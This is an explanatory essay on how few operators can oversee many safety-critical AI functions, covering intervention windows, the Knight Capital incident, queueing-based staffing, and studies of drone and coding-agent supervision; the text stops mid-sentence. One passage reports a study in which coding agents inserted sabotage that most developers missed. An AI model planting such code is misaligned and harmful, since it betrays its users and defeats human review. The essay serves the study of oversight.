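# Overseeing many safety-critical AI functions at once: human limits, shared failures and remedies

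## What has to be overseen, and how much time a person has to act

Human oversight of AI systems means watching them while they run and stepping in when they go wrong. In power grids and chemical plants, one person in a control room has for decades watched many automatic controllers at once, which engineers call supervisory control. AI systems now make more of the decisions in such places and in some new ones. They decide, for example, how much chlorine goes into drinking water and when a driverless car brakes. Often a few people are responsible for dozens of these systems at once. The first question is whether those people have time to act, which has to be settled before asking whether they are alert or well trained.

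Here, a *function* is one task that an AI system runs and whose failure can injure people or do serious damage. The *operator* is the person who monitors functions and can intervene in them. A function is safety-critical because of the consequences of its failure, regardless of how often it fails. A water company's dosing controller therefore qualifies even if it errs only once in ten years, while a program that drafts the company's newsletter does not, even if it is wrong every day.

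Nine government agencies from seven countries, led by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC), draw a similar line in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. They reserve the word "safety" for physical systems that can harm people or property, such as those that deliver chemicals, operate a dam or direct road traffic. Their guidance places predictive machine-learning models close to the equipment and large language models mostly in the business offices, and it advises that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions for such systems. The EU's AI Act attaches duties to a similar category, classing an AI system as high-risk when it serves as a safety component of certain regulated products (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, *Regulating AI Agents*,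 2026).

An operator monitoring forty machines can't keep track of what each one was doing a minute ago, as they usually could with a single machine. A fault in one machine may also have to wait while the operator deals with another. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) draws on earlier research to describe how people in monitoring roles detect failures later and need time to reconstruct the state of the system before they can intervene. More autonomy can also increase the number of things one person supervises while shortening the time available for each. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, an AI system continuously reassigns tasks to military units, so the number of items each officer must watch depends on how fast the system produces them rather than on how many officers are on duty.

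### Watching and stopping

Laws and company policies often use "oversight" and "control" interchangeably. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reviewed the literature on both and proposed a distinction. They define control as operational, acting before or during the event. Examples are a hard limit in the software and a person with a working shutdown switch. Oversight either sits at the level of management and policy or comes after the event, and it works by detecting failures, repairing them, or giving people reasons to prevent the next one. Examples are an anomaly alarm and an exercise in which testers attack a system before its release.

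Manheim and Homewood conclude that all preventive oversight ultimately needs control. An alarm can prevent an accident only if a person or device can then stop the process.

The boundary between oversight and control is not always clear. Manheim and Homewood accept that a factory line with a human inspector at the end can be described as an automated line under outside oversight or as a single system with a built-in control. They leave the choice to management, as long as somebody writes down what the inspector is there to achieve. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, don't separate the two. They define human oversight as monitoring plus intervening, and judge it by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. But they too require that the overseer has both the understanding to see that action is needed and the causal influence to carry it out, so the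 disagreement is mostly about terminology. The narrower terms are more useful for someone drawing up a list of functions, because that person must then state separately what stops each one.

### Four steps against a clock

To intervene, an operator has to notice the fault, understand it, decide what to do, and act. If any one of these steps fails, so does the intervention. For example, when a chlorine reading starts to climb, the operator has to see it, work out that the dosing pump is at fault and the sensor is fine, choose to shut the outlet instead of trimming the dose, and shut it. The four steps come from the study of human error in nuclear plants. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus, 2020) describes a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission method for estimating how likely staff are to fail at a task, and calls the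 steps detection, understanding, decisionmaking and action execution. It adds a fifth, coordination between teams, for jobs that need more than one team.

Against these steps runs the *intervention window*, the time between the first sign of a fault and the moment when harm can no longer be prevented. The basic condition for relying on a person is then

notice + understand + decide + act < intervention window

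where "act" includes the time the equipment takes to respond. An operator with many functions needs another term on the left, for the wait before he or she is free to start. The right-hand side doesn't stretch to accommodate any of this, because the physics of the process sets it (or the speed of a market, in the case below). Manheim and Homewood list the violation of this condition, which they call a speed mismatch, among the most critical general ways in which supervision fails. There is experimental support for treating time as the first thing to check: in the studies of remote and multi-object supervision that Richard and colleagues reviewed, the time available was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether a person took over successfully, and often mattered more than experience.

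Comparing two averages isn't enough, though. Xing and colleagues treat both the time available and the time required as uncertain quantities, and calculate the probability of failure that this uncertainty causes, written P<sub>t</sub>. Some invented numbers show why it matters. Let the window average 10 minutes and the four steps 7 minutes, each with a standard deviation of 2 minutes. On average there are three minutes to spare. But if the two times vary independently and follow a normal distribution, the steps overrun the window about 14 times in 100. The person may also get a step wrong with plenty of time in hand, and the method gives that probability its own symbol, P<sub>c</sub>. The two combine as

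probability of failure = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>)

so a P<sub>c</sub> of 5% brings the total in this example to about 19%. The nuclear method's error rates describe trained crews at plants they know well, and it would be rash to carry them over to someone supervising a fleet of AI agents. The arithmetic of time carries over without difficulty.

Having enough time also doesn't guarantee understanding. Manheim and Homewood give the example of a language model that changes code in a complex system. A person could study the change for hours and still not see what it will do, since even the developers of such systems often can't tell. Manheim and Homewood conclude that real-time oversight of such changes isn't meaningful, and that testing or formal proof is needed instead.

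### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

A well-documented case of competent people running out of time to act comes from finance. It injured nobody and involved an ordinary trading program with no AI, so its lessons are mainly about timing. Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for roughly a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. One of its systems, a router called SMARS, split customers' "parent" orders into smaller "child" orders and sent those to the exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight accepted the SEC's order without admitting or denying the findings.

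The fault had been in the router for years. Knight had stopped using a feature called Power Peg in 2003 but had left its code in place. The feature relied on a counter to stop sending child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. In late July 2012, Knight rolled out new router code, which reused the switch that had once turned on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the router's eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check.

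The first sign came at about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts and its staff generally didn't read them, so nobody acted on the fault in the 89 minutes before it began to cost the firm money.

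At 9:30 seven servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders had been filled. In about 45 minutes, while processing 212 small customer orders, the router produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight was left holding about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owing about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't have. It lost more than $460 million, over $10 million a minute. *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (Los Angeles Times, 2013) described the firm as pushed to the edge of bankruptcy.

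Senior staff noticed the problem at the second opportunity, when they saw a large position building up in one of the firm's accounts at the open. They then spent the time trying to understand it. The account collected positions from several sources, so nobody could quickly tell where these were coming from, and the monitoring tool lagged under the heavy trading and gave inaccurate figures. Knight also had no procedure for deciding what to do in this kind of incident, and the technology team looked for the bug while the router went on trading. When they did act, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which set off Power Peg on those servers as well and made things worse.

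Knight had a $2 million limit for the account, but no automatic control enforced it and the monitoring tool didn't display it. The two unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion, which over 45 minutes is an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account would have passed its limit in about one second, too quickly for any operator to complete the four steps.

Even a later cut-off would have greatly reduced Knight's loss. The loss surely didn't build up quite evenly, but if it had, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited it to around $50 million. Staff can disconnect a router as soon as they know it is malfunctioning, without first finding the cause, which they need to know only to repair it. The SEC found that the technology staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Agreeing on such a rule in advance removes most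 of the time needed for the second step and nearly all of it for the third.

The 97 e-mails are easier to interpret in hindsight, and cutting a broker off from the market at the opening bell is expensive if the alarm is false. Still, the remedies the SEC named were modest. A second review of the installation could have revealed the missed server. A control that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it would have addressed the fault directly. Knight already had automatic shutdown elsewhere, for certain strategies of one trading group.

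### Making the list

Knight had also reviewed its own safeguards the year before. According to the SEC, it largely listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. When the SEC (2013) announced the $12 million penalty, one of its enforcement officials said that firms should go through each component of each system and ask what would happen if it failed and what would limit the harm. A list for oversight therefore starts with the functions and their failures, then covers the safeguards. For each function, it needs at least the following:

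- The window, for the worst fault that is reasonably likely. It starts at the first sign an operator could actually see and ends at the last moment when an action still helps. If a function can fail in several ways, the shortest window counts. Where harm builds up gradually, as at Knight, someone has to name the amount of harm that is tolerable and measure the window up to that point.
- The severity of the harm if nobody intervenes, including how many people it reaches.
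- Whether anyone can undo the harm. Banks catch some fraud only after the money has moved and can then reverse the payment, which is Manheim and Homewood's example of a failure that later correction can handle. Nobody can reverse a glass of water that someone has drunk.
- The *safe state*, meaning the condition the function falls back to when it fails or gets no answer.

The last entry deserves some suspicion. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car that pulls over and waits for instructions when it meets trouble. This is a reasonable safe state as long as somebody is there to notice, but not once the operator starts using the same car for deliveries with nobody inside. (A state that is safe for one function can also be unsafe when many enter it together.) Their template for documenting supervision therefore has fields for the conditions under which a safeguard works, the ways it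 can fail, and a date or occasion for reviewing it. Adding those columns takes little work.

From the list, one can choose whether a person approves each action beforehand (human in the loop), watches with the power to veto (on the loop), or reviews afterwards (after the loop). A large practical difference between the first two is that if nobody responds, the action is blocked under approval but goes ahead under a veto.

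Approval therefore suits actions that are severe and hard to undo, if the function can wait. The delay is itself a drawback, and the window has to be long enough to cover the wait for the operator as well as the four steps. Approval also suits rare actions better than frequent ones. Richard and colleagues warn that when people approve nearly every recommendation, the system has in effect taken over the decision, and they advise recording when operators refuse and why. Manheim and Homewood say that systems that include a person only to tick a box give a mere veneer of oversight.

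A veto suits actions that run for a while, can be interrupted, and do little harm before someone interrupts them. It works only if the full time condition holds, with a margin. It also relies on the operator to notice a problem without being prompted, even though attention lapses.

Reviewing actions afterwards is suitable only when someone can repair the consequences at an acceptable cost. Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation as a crude measure of what review achieves. If reviewers check half of a function's actions, recognise 80% of the faults among them and can correct 90% of those, review repairs 36% of the faults. That may be enough for misrouted invoices. If the harm is irreversible, the remediation rate is zero and review repairs nothing, although what reviewers learn can still prevent the next failure.

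### When the window is too short for anyone

Some functions fail all of these tests because the harm is severe and irreversible and a person has only seconds to act. These functions need automatic safeguards. Manheim and Homewood give the example of fuel injection in a car engine, which works far too fast for human oversight, so engineers keep it safe by building limits into the controller. Medical infusion pumps have fixed dose ranges, and industrial robots work inside cages. People monitor both, but the dose limits and cages work without anyone having to act.

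The equivalent for an AI agent is a check at the point where the model's output becomes a command. Richard and colleagues describe rule languages in which testers specify, for instance, which kinds of action need prior authorisation, and a separate checker blocks violations before they take effect. In a two-stage version, engineers do the slow work of formally verifying a policy for the agent before deployment, and at run time the checker only compares each proposed action with that policy. The method works for sharp limits, such as a maximum dose. A goal in ordinary language, such as "keep the network running sensibly", is too vague for anyone to prove that an action complies with it.

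A limit on the wrong quantity can also protect less than it appears to. Knight had a cap that kept orders within 9.5% of the best market price. The cap could not stop a large number of orders at ordinary prices, and it did not apply to the 212 orders in question because they had arrived before the market opened. Manheim and Homewood argue from control theory that designing any limit requires knowledge of the system and enough feedback from it, and that limits cannot cover a system whose context keeps changing or whose scope of action is open-ended. They insist that some deployments cannot be meaningfully supervised by any existing method. If a function leaves people too little time to act and its behaviour is too open-ended for limits, it is sensible not to give that function to an AI system.

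People still oversee a function that has automatic protection, but they do it before and after the protection acts. They set the limits, approve any change to them, and study each trip afterwards.

### The example control centre

An invented water utility can make this concrete. Its control centre has 60 AI functions. Each one makes a *request* every 2 hours on average, a request being any call on an operator's attention, whether an alarm, a question or an action that awaits approval. A request takes 3 minutes of work, and the utility requires that work on it starts within 5 minutes. (How many operators it takes to meet that requirement is a separate calculation.)

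A request may wait 5 minutes and then take 3 to handle, so the operator may not finish until 8 minutes after it appears. The window must also cover the time from the first sign of the fault to the request, and the time the valves or pumps need to respond. A function with a window of less than 8 minutes therefore cannot count on a person in this room. The windows below are illustrative and would differ between real networks.

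| Function | Fault considered | Window | Can anyone undo the harm? | Safe state | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chlorine dosing | Dose rises to several times its target | 4 minutes | No, once people drink the water | Outlet closed, customers supplied from stored water | Later review, behind an automatic limit and shut-off |
| Pump scheduling | A reservoir drains because too few pumps run | 6 hours | Yes, until the reservoir runs low | Simple level switches start and stop the pumps | Veto |
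| Leak isolation | A main bursts, or the function mistakes a healthy main for a burst one | 20 minutes | Partly | Depends on the main | Approval beforehand |

Chlorine dosing is the most dangerous function, but it is easy to classify. Overdosed water passes the last valve that could stop it 4 minutes after the analyser first shows a high reading, and a request to an operator may go unopened for longer than that. The AI system may therefore choose the dose only within a band enforced by a simple conventional controller, and a high reading closes the outlet automatically. Closing the outlet is a better fallback than stopping the chlorine, which would send out undisinfected water, or holding the last dose, which may be the faulty one. An operator reviews the doses later. Widening the band needs a person's approval first, because it is a rare and serious change that can wait a day.

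Operators have time to correct a bad pump schedule. The AI system decides which pumps run over the coming hours, largely to use cheap electricity, and a bad plan shows up as a reservoir level that drifts away from the forecast. Overruling the plan two hours late costs some money but loses no water. Requiring approval for every pump start would therefore give operators more requests to handle without making anyone safer.

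When the pressure drops, the leak isolation function requests approval to close valves on either side of the suspected burst. It takes 2 minutes to reach the confidence needed for a request, which may then wait up to 5 minutes. The operator needs 3 minutes to check and decide, and the valves need 4 minutes to close slowly enough not to damage the pipes. That takes up to 14 of the 20 minutes before the flood does its damage, leaving 6 minutes in case the operator is slow or the flood is fast. Waiting for approval is worth the water lost, because a mistaken closure can cut off thousands of homes. It is harder to settle what should happen if nobody answers, because closing the valves and leaving them open can both do harm. On a main that serves only houses, the utility might let the valves start closing automatically at minute 14, so that they finish 2 minutes before the flood does its damage.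 On the main that feeds a hospital, it might keep them open and send a crew. The two mains then need separate lines in the list, although the same software controls both.

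## How many functions one person can supervise

The timings for the water utility allowed each request to wait up to 5 minutes for an operator. Whether the centre can meet that limit depends on how many people are on duty, how often the functions make requests, and how long each request takes. The simplest calculation overestimates how many functions one person can supervise.

### Fan-out

*Fan-out* is the number of functions one operator can serve by using every minute of the shift. It comes from robotics, where researchers wanted to know how many ground robots one person could handle. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, build it from two times. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to bring it back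 up. While one robot is fine on its own, the operator can attend to others, so

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

where the 1 stands for the robot that has the operator's attention. In the example centre each function makes a request every 120 minutes on average, and a request takes 3 minutes, which leaves 117 minutes of neglect time. That gives 117/3 + 1 = 40 functions per operator. Dividing the whole cycle by the interaction time (120/3) gives the same answer with less effort. The centre's 60 functions would then need one and a half operators, so two.

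An operator with 40 functions receives 20 requests an hour, each taking 3 minutes, which adds up to 60 minutes of work. The operator can keep up if the requests arrive exactly 3 minutes apart. If two arrive together, one has to wait, and the operator has no spare time to catch up. When requests arrive at random, the backlog tends to grow throughout the shift.

One rough correction is to cap the share of time an operator is busy. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people who were busy more than 70% of the time performed significantly worse. A 70% cap lowers the estimate from 40 functions to 28. But the utility still can't tell from this how long a request will wait, which it needs to compare with the intervention windows.

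### How long a request waits

The standard tool for this is the Erlang C formula, named after the Danish mathematician A. K. Erlang, who studied waiting in telephone exchanges early in the twentieth century. It describes several operators sharing a single queue, where whoever is free takes the request that has waited longest. Requests arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate. Handling times follow an exponential distribution, so many are short and a few are long.

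The first input is the load, *a*, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the handling time. The centre receives 30 requests an hour at 3 minutes each, so *a* is 90 minutes of work per hour, or 1.5 operators. With *c* operators on duty (*c* has to be larger than *a*), the probability that a new request finds all of them busy is

P(all busy) = B / (1 + a + a<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + a<sup>c−1</sup>/(c−1)! + B), where B = (a<sup>c</sup>/c!) × c/(c − a)

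The terms before B in the denominator are the relative likelihoods of having no requests in the room, one request, two requests and so on, up to the last state in which somebody is still free. B adds up all the states in which nobody is. The fraction is therefore the share of time during which every operator is occupied. The probability of waiting longer than a time *t* follows from it, with *h* for the average handling time:

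P(wait > t) = P(all busy) × e<sup>−(c−a)t/h</sup>

The spare capacity, c − a, clears the queue. Long waits become rarer as spare capacity increases.

For three operators, B is 0.5625 × 2 = 1.125 and the other terms add up to 3.625, so all three are busy when 1.125/4.75 = 23.7% of requests arrive. For a 5-minute wait, the exponent is −1.5 × 5/3 = −2.5. Multiplying 23.7% by e^−2.5, or 0.082, gives a 1.9% chance that a request waits longer than 5 minutes.

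| Operators on duty | Functions per operator | Time spent on requests | Request finds all busy | Average wait | Wait over 5 minutes | Late requests per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 75% | 64% | 3.9 minutes | 28% | 201 |
| 3 | 20 | 50% | 24% | 28 seconds | 1.9% | 14 |
| 4 | 15 | 38% | 7.5% | 5 seconds | 0.12% | about 1 |

Two operators, the number suggested by fan-out, would start more than a quarter of the requests late. Adding a third operator would cut the number of late starts by a factor of 14. The three would spend half their time on requests. Their idle time keeps waits short, though a manager may see it as a reason to remove one of them.

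Delays matter more for some requests than for others. A leak must be isolated within 20 minutes to prevent flood damage, and everything apart from the wait takes 9 minutes, so the request can wait up to 11. About 10% of requests wait longer than that with two operators, compared with about 0.1% with three. Pump-scheduling requests can wait for hours, so the centre could handle leaks first with little harm.

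Sharing one queue also keeps the number of late requests down. If the three operators each handled only their own 20 functions, each would be a separate queue with one operator and a load of 0.5. The formula then gives 22% late requests instead of 1.9%, because one operator can be idle while another has three requests waiting. However, sharing requires every operator to know all 60 functions well enough to handle any of them in 3 minutes.

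### What the formula assumes

None of the assumptions holds exactly in a real control room. The table lists each one and the direction in which it is likely to fail. The percentages are again for three operators.

| Assumption | How it can fail | Effect on waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Requests are independent | One fault makes many functions call at once | Much longer; this needs its own planning |
| The average rate is steady | A busy hour brings 45 requests instead of 30 | Longer: 16% late |
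| A request takes 3 minutes on average | Operators need 4 | Longer: 13% late |
| Handling times are exponential | Nearly all requests take the same time | Shorter |
| | A few requests take half an hour | Longer |
| Any operator can take any request | Each knows only 20 functions | Longer: 22% late |
| A free operator starts at once | The operator is on a break or hasn't noticed | Longer |
| One visit settles a request | A wrong answer brings it back | Longer |
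| The oldest request goes first | Urgent ones go first | Shorter for those, longer for the rest |
| The rate doesn't depend on the queue | A function awaiting an answer makes no new requests | Slightly shorter |

Most of the likely failures lengthen the wait, so 1.9% is closer to a best case than a forecast. If each request takes one minute longer, perhaps because the operator has to remember what a function was doing, nearly seven times as many requests start late. A fourth operator would help protect against such delays. In the busy hour with 45 requests, four operators would start 1.3% of them late.

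### Requests that cannot wait at all

Erlang C assumes that requests can wait in a queue, so it doesn't suit cases where a supervisor must respond within a few seconds. *Cooperation for Scalable Supervision of Autonomy in Mixed Traffic* (Hickert, Li and Wu, 2021) models such a case, in which remote supervisors help self-driving cars merge onto a highway. A computer checks whether the merging car and a car already on the highway could both reach the merge point within a set warning time if each accelerated as hard as possible. If they could, a supervisor takes control until the merge is over. The warning time is 5 to 8 seconds, which is how long people needed to take over a vehicle safely in an earlier experiment.

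A car that finds no free supervisor merges without one. The share of cars to which this happens comes from a related formula, often called Erlang B:

P(unserved) = (a<sup>k</sup>/k!) / (1 + a + a<sup>2</sup>/2! + … + a<sup>k</sup>/k!)

for *k* supervisors. It is a harsher standard. If none of the water utility's requests could wait, three operators would miss 13% of them, and it would take five to get below 2%.

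*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) then applied the model to traffic data. It used sensor counts from interstate highways in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties to simulate the traffic on Wednesday, 1 August 2018, and counted the risky merges at 1,097 merge points. In every scenario, remote supervision needed over 99% fewer people than putting a supervisor in each car. Pooling supervisors across counties reduced the number needed further, for the same reason that a shared queue helps the water utility.

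That 99% depends on the assumptions that supervisors handle only merges, that the cars can keep their lane and manage the rest of the drive, and that every supervisor is a capable, attentive driver. No person took part in the simulation, so it doesn't show whether anyone could take over one unfamiliar car after another at 5 seconds' notice for a whole shift.

The finding about cooperation seems more useful outside traffic. When cars already on the highway moved over to make room for a merging one, the reliability of supervision improved by an average of 3.67 orders of magnitude, a factor of nearly 5,000. Hickert, Li and Wu also found that, with cooperating cars, the number of supervisors needed per car falls as the share of self-driving cars rises. Anyone short of operators should therefore look for ways to prevent requests, as well as for more people.

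### When people supervise real screens

Cummings and Mitchell ran an experiment in which twelve participants, most of them military officers or trainees and nine with piloting experience, each supervised four simulated drones on a mission to attack air defences. Participants replanned routes when circumstances changed and, in most versions of the planning display, armed and fired the weapons. The four versions ranged from a plain table to a system that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Each person completed two 30-minute sessions, with 7 unexpected changes in the easier one and 13 in the harder.

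In the study, drones that needed attention waited an average of 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone, and 264 seconds when the operator was idle but hadn't noticed the need. Unnoticed needs accounted for 63% of all waiting time in the easier sessions and 72% in the harder ones. Total waiting time also includes the time drones waited while the operator worked on them.

Cummings and Mitchell then put the waits into the fan-out formula:

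fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + wait time) + 1

This lowered the estimated capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on the display. The estimate fell by 36% even for the version with the veto, which left the operator with the least to do. The worst results came from a display that warned of busy periods ahead and recommended ways to avoid them. Participants became absorbed in improving the schedule and lost track of the drones. With only three people per display, the comparison between displays is weak, and Cummings and Mitchell caution that the small number limits how far the results generalise.

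In the example centre, an average wait of one minute would reduce fan-out from 40 to about 30. The revised formula penalises waiting more than it describes workload, because it counts waiting as work. An operator who has failed to notice a request isn't busy, and supervising fewer functions won't necessarily help. Staffing calculations are cleaner if they count handling time as load and add the delay in noticing to the total time that must fit within the intervention window. A delay of 264 seconds would use up nearly all of the 5 minutes that the utility allows, even with no other requests in the queue.

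*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested a fan-out figure more directly, in an experiment with a mixed-reality display built for supervising drones that inspect buildings. In pilot sessions, people took 5 seconds to relaunch a charged drone, 38 seconds to fly one by hand after a fault and 51 seconds to change a route. The average, weighted by how often each job came up, was 24.8 seconds. Each drone needed attention every 263 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 263/24.8 = 10.6 drones.

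Six experienced pilots then supervised simulated fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones for 7 minutes each, in varying order. Xu and colleagues froze the simulation three times per session, hid the display and asked the pilots what was happening.

| | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pilot's time needed, from the fan-out figure | 47% | 94% | 142% |
| Awareness of drone status and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
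| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Pilots' awareness of the drones' safety fell sharply between 5 and 10 drones, below the calculated limit of 10.6. Xu and colleagues call that limit an upper bound and regard 5 to 10 as the practical range. Output per drone was only slightly lower in fleets of 10 than in fleets of 5. Even the drop at 15 may have come partly from a shortage of wall left to cover, since those fleets covered about 90% of the 532 points available. A company that judged its staffing by productivity could easily settle on 10 drones per pilot without noticing that its pilots had become less aware of the drones' safety.

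With 15 drones, the pilots did not have time for all the jobs, so they did fewer of them. One pilot said he stopped optimising routes and concentrated on keeping the drones safe, while another recommended giving up manual flying and letting the drones fly themselves. These numbers are rough because they come from six pilots in short sessions, but dropping tasks probably explains how some demonstrations reach very high numbers of drones or robots per person. *GURU* (2026) cites field studies from a US military research programme in which one person supervised 100 robots of different types. That person's measured workload repeatedly crossed the threshold for overload. US civil rules for small drones still limit a pilot to one aircraft at a time without a waiver.

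### Several AI agents at once

Many software developers now face a similar problem because they run several AI coding agents in parallel. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ParallelPilot*, interviewed 14 developers who did this regularly. Most ran two to four agents at a time, typically three, and they described missing the moment when an agent had stalled or needed an answer. The drone study found similar unnoticed waits, but these developers had chosen how many agents to run.

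Long and colleagues then built a dashboard that shows which agents need attention, along with tools for dividing up the work and logging what each agent did. They tested these tools on 16 developers. Each developer had 20 minutes for six small programming tasks with the tools and 20 minutes for a matched set without them. With the tools, the average peak number of agents per person rose from 2.31 to 3.25, and the average number of tasks completed rose from 4.2 to 5.7. But the developers did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful at redirecting an agent that had gone wrong.

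The experiment didn't measure whether participants caught dangerous errors. They didn't have to review the code, so 3.25 is the number of agents people can keep busy, and the number they can supervise safely could be lower. Long and colleagues cite another study, of more than 100 developers working with coding agents, in which 94% failed to detect sabotage that the agent had inserted. Even among those who received an explicit warning, 56% accepted the malicious code. An experiment to set a safe limit would ideally measure both how many agents people can keep busy and how often they catch planted errors, as the number of agents rises from one to about ten.

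The coding studies also suggest that interaction time may include more than answering an agent's questions. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, found that oversight begins while they configure an agent and plan its task, and continues through checking the result. Counting only the agent's questions leaves out most of that work. For the water utility, the 3 minutes per request excludes similar work, such as reviewing last night's chlorine doses or approving a new limit.

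### Waymo's 43 cars per person

*Advice, not control* (2026), by the driverless-taxi company Waymo, reports that as of 17 February 2026, about 70 human remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 43 vehicles per agent, coincidentally close to the fan-out of 40 in the example centre, but the ratio is easy to misread.

The 3,000 cars are Waymo's whole fleet, including those that are charging, being cleaned or parked for the night. Waymo reports more than four million miles of driving a week. It gives no average speed, but assuming 15 miles an hour including stops, about 1,600 cars are on the road at a typical moment, or 23 per agent. The 70 agents also include a response team that deals with collisions and emergency services, so fewer are free for ordinary questions.

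The agents also do much less than a supervisor would. Waymo states that they do not continuously monitor any vehicle. A car sends a request when its software needs information, an agent answers, and the software can use the advice or reject it. Judging whether there are enough agents would require the number of requests and the time each takes. Hickert, Yan and Wu report that another company's cars, Cruise's in San Francisco, triggered a remote intervention every 2.5 to 5 miles on average. At that rate, Waymo's mileage would produce between 68 and 136 requests per agent per hour, leaving less than a minute for each. Presumably Waymo's cars send requests much less often, or agents answer them in seconds.

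A more serious limitation is that a car only sends a request when its software detects that it needs help. If the software misjudges a situation with full confidence, no person is alerted. Every queueing calculation in this section has the same limitation. Fan-out can therefore rise without any gain in reliability. If the utility retuned its functions to make a request every 3 hours instead of every 2, fan-out would rise from 40 to 60, even if the functions had merely stopped sending requests in doubtful cases. Fan-out reflects the burden of interrupting a person but not the risk of letting the software agent carry on, and Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, describes the choice as a trade between the two.

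### Choosing a number and keeping to it

Someone in the control room therefore has to check functions that haven't sent a request. If the operators glance at each of the 60 functions for 10 seconds every 15 minutes, this adds 40 minutes of work per hour to the 90 minutes of requests. Waiting times hardly change, because an operator can break off a glance when a request arrives, but three operators would now be busy 72% of the time, just above the 70% at which performance suffers. Four would be busy 54% of the time. Three operators are thus the minimum for answering requests, and there is a good case for a fourth if they also have to monitor. Each of the four would supervise 15 functions, well under half the original fan-out. Keeping four seats filled around the clock takes about 17 people working 40 hours a week, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

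The load will sometimes exceed what one person can supervise. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum review load per person for each level of risk, and tracking measures such as the age of the queue and the number of approvals per hour. Above the maximum, the organisation has to slow the system down, pause low-priority agents or add reviewers. Extra reviewers take time to arrive, so for the first few minutes the organisation can only slow the system or pause agents, and this works only for functions that can safely wait. The water utility could safely delay pump-scheduling requests for an hour, but not its response to a suspected burst main.

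## Why people miss things when they monitor, and how to design alarms and approval requests

With four operators on duty, the water utility has enough time to answer requests and glance at the functions that haven't sent any. The operators will still miss some faults, because attention drops during a quiet watch, people check a reliable machine less often, and after years of automation they may no longer recognise a fault when they see one. Psychologists have studied these problems since the 1940s, mostly with tasks much simpler than a real control room, so the size of the effects is less certain than their existence.

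### Watching for something rare

During the Second World War, British radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more contacts the longer they had been watching. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, reproduced the problem in a laboratory and described it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948). Each participant sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one step per second. Twelve times in every half-hour the pointer jumped two steps, and the participant had to press a key in response. Participants missed about 16% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour.

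This fall in detection as a watch goes on is called the *vigilance decrement*. It can happen because a tired person becomes worse at telling a signal from the background, which psychologists call a loss of sensitivity. It can also happen when the person sees just as well but demands more evidence before responding, because nothing has happened for so long. Rest should help with the loss of sensitivity, while more frequent signals might be enough to make the person less cautious.

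See, Howe and colleagues pooled 42 studies in *Meta-Analysis of the Sensitivity Decrement in Vigilance* (1995) and found that sensitivity falls over time, but by an amount that depends heavily on the task, including how fast events arrive and whether people have to compare each one with a remembered standard. Thomson, Besner and Smilek (2016) disputed part of this evidence. They argued that when people raise almost no false alarms, as in many experiments, the usual calculation can show a loss of sensitivity when people have only become more cautious. Peter Hancock argued in *In Search of Vigilance* (2013) that experimenters partly create the vigilance decrement by confining people to a dull task they would never choose.

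Control room operators talk, move around and handle requests, which should keep them more alert than the participants in Mackworth's clock test. But his participants had 24 signals an hour to look for, whereas a chlorine controller might produce one real fault in ten years, which should make it easier to miss. His percentages are therefore a poor guide to how much the utility's operators will miss. Someone who glances at 60 screens every 15 minutes may still not notice what is on them.

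### Checking less because the system is usually right

People can miss faults even when they aren't bored. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993), Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people three jobs on a simple flight simulator: keeping a target centred, managing fuel and watching engine gauges. Automation corrected most of the gauge faults, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed. For some participants, the automation corrected the same share of faults throughout, either 14 of every 16 or 9 of every 16. For others, it switched between those two rates every ten minutes.

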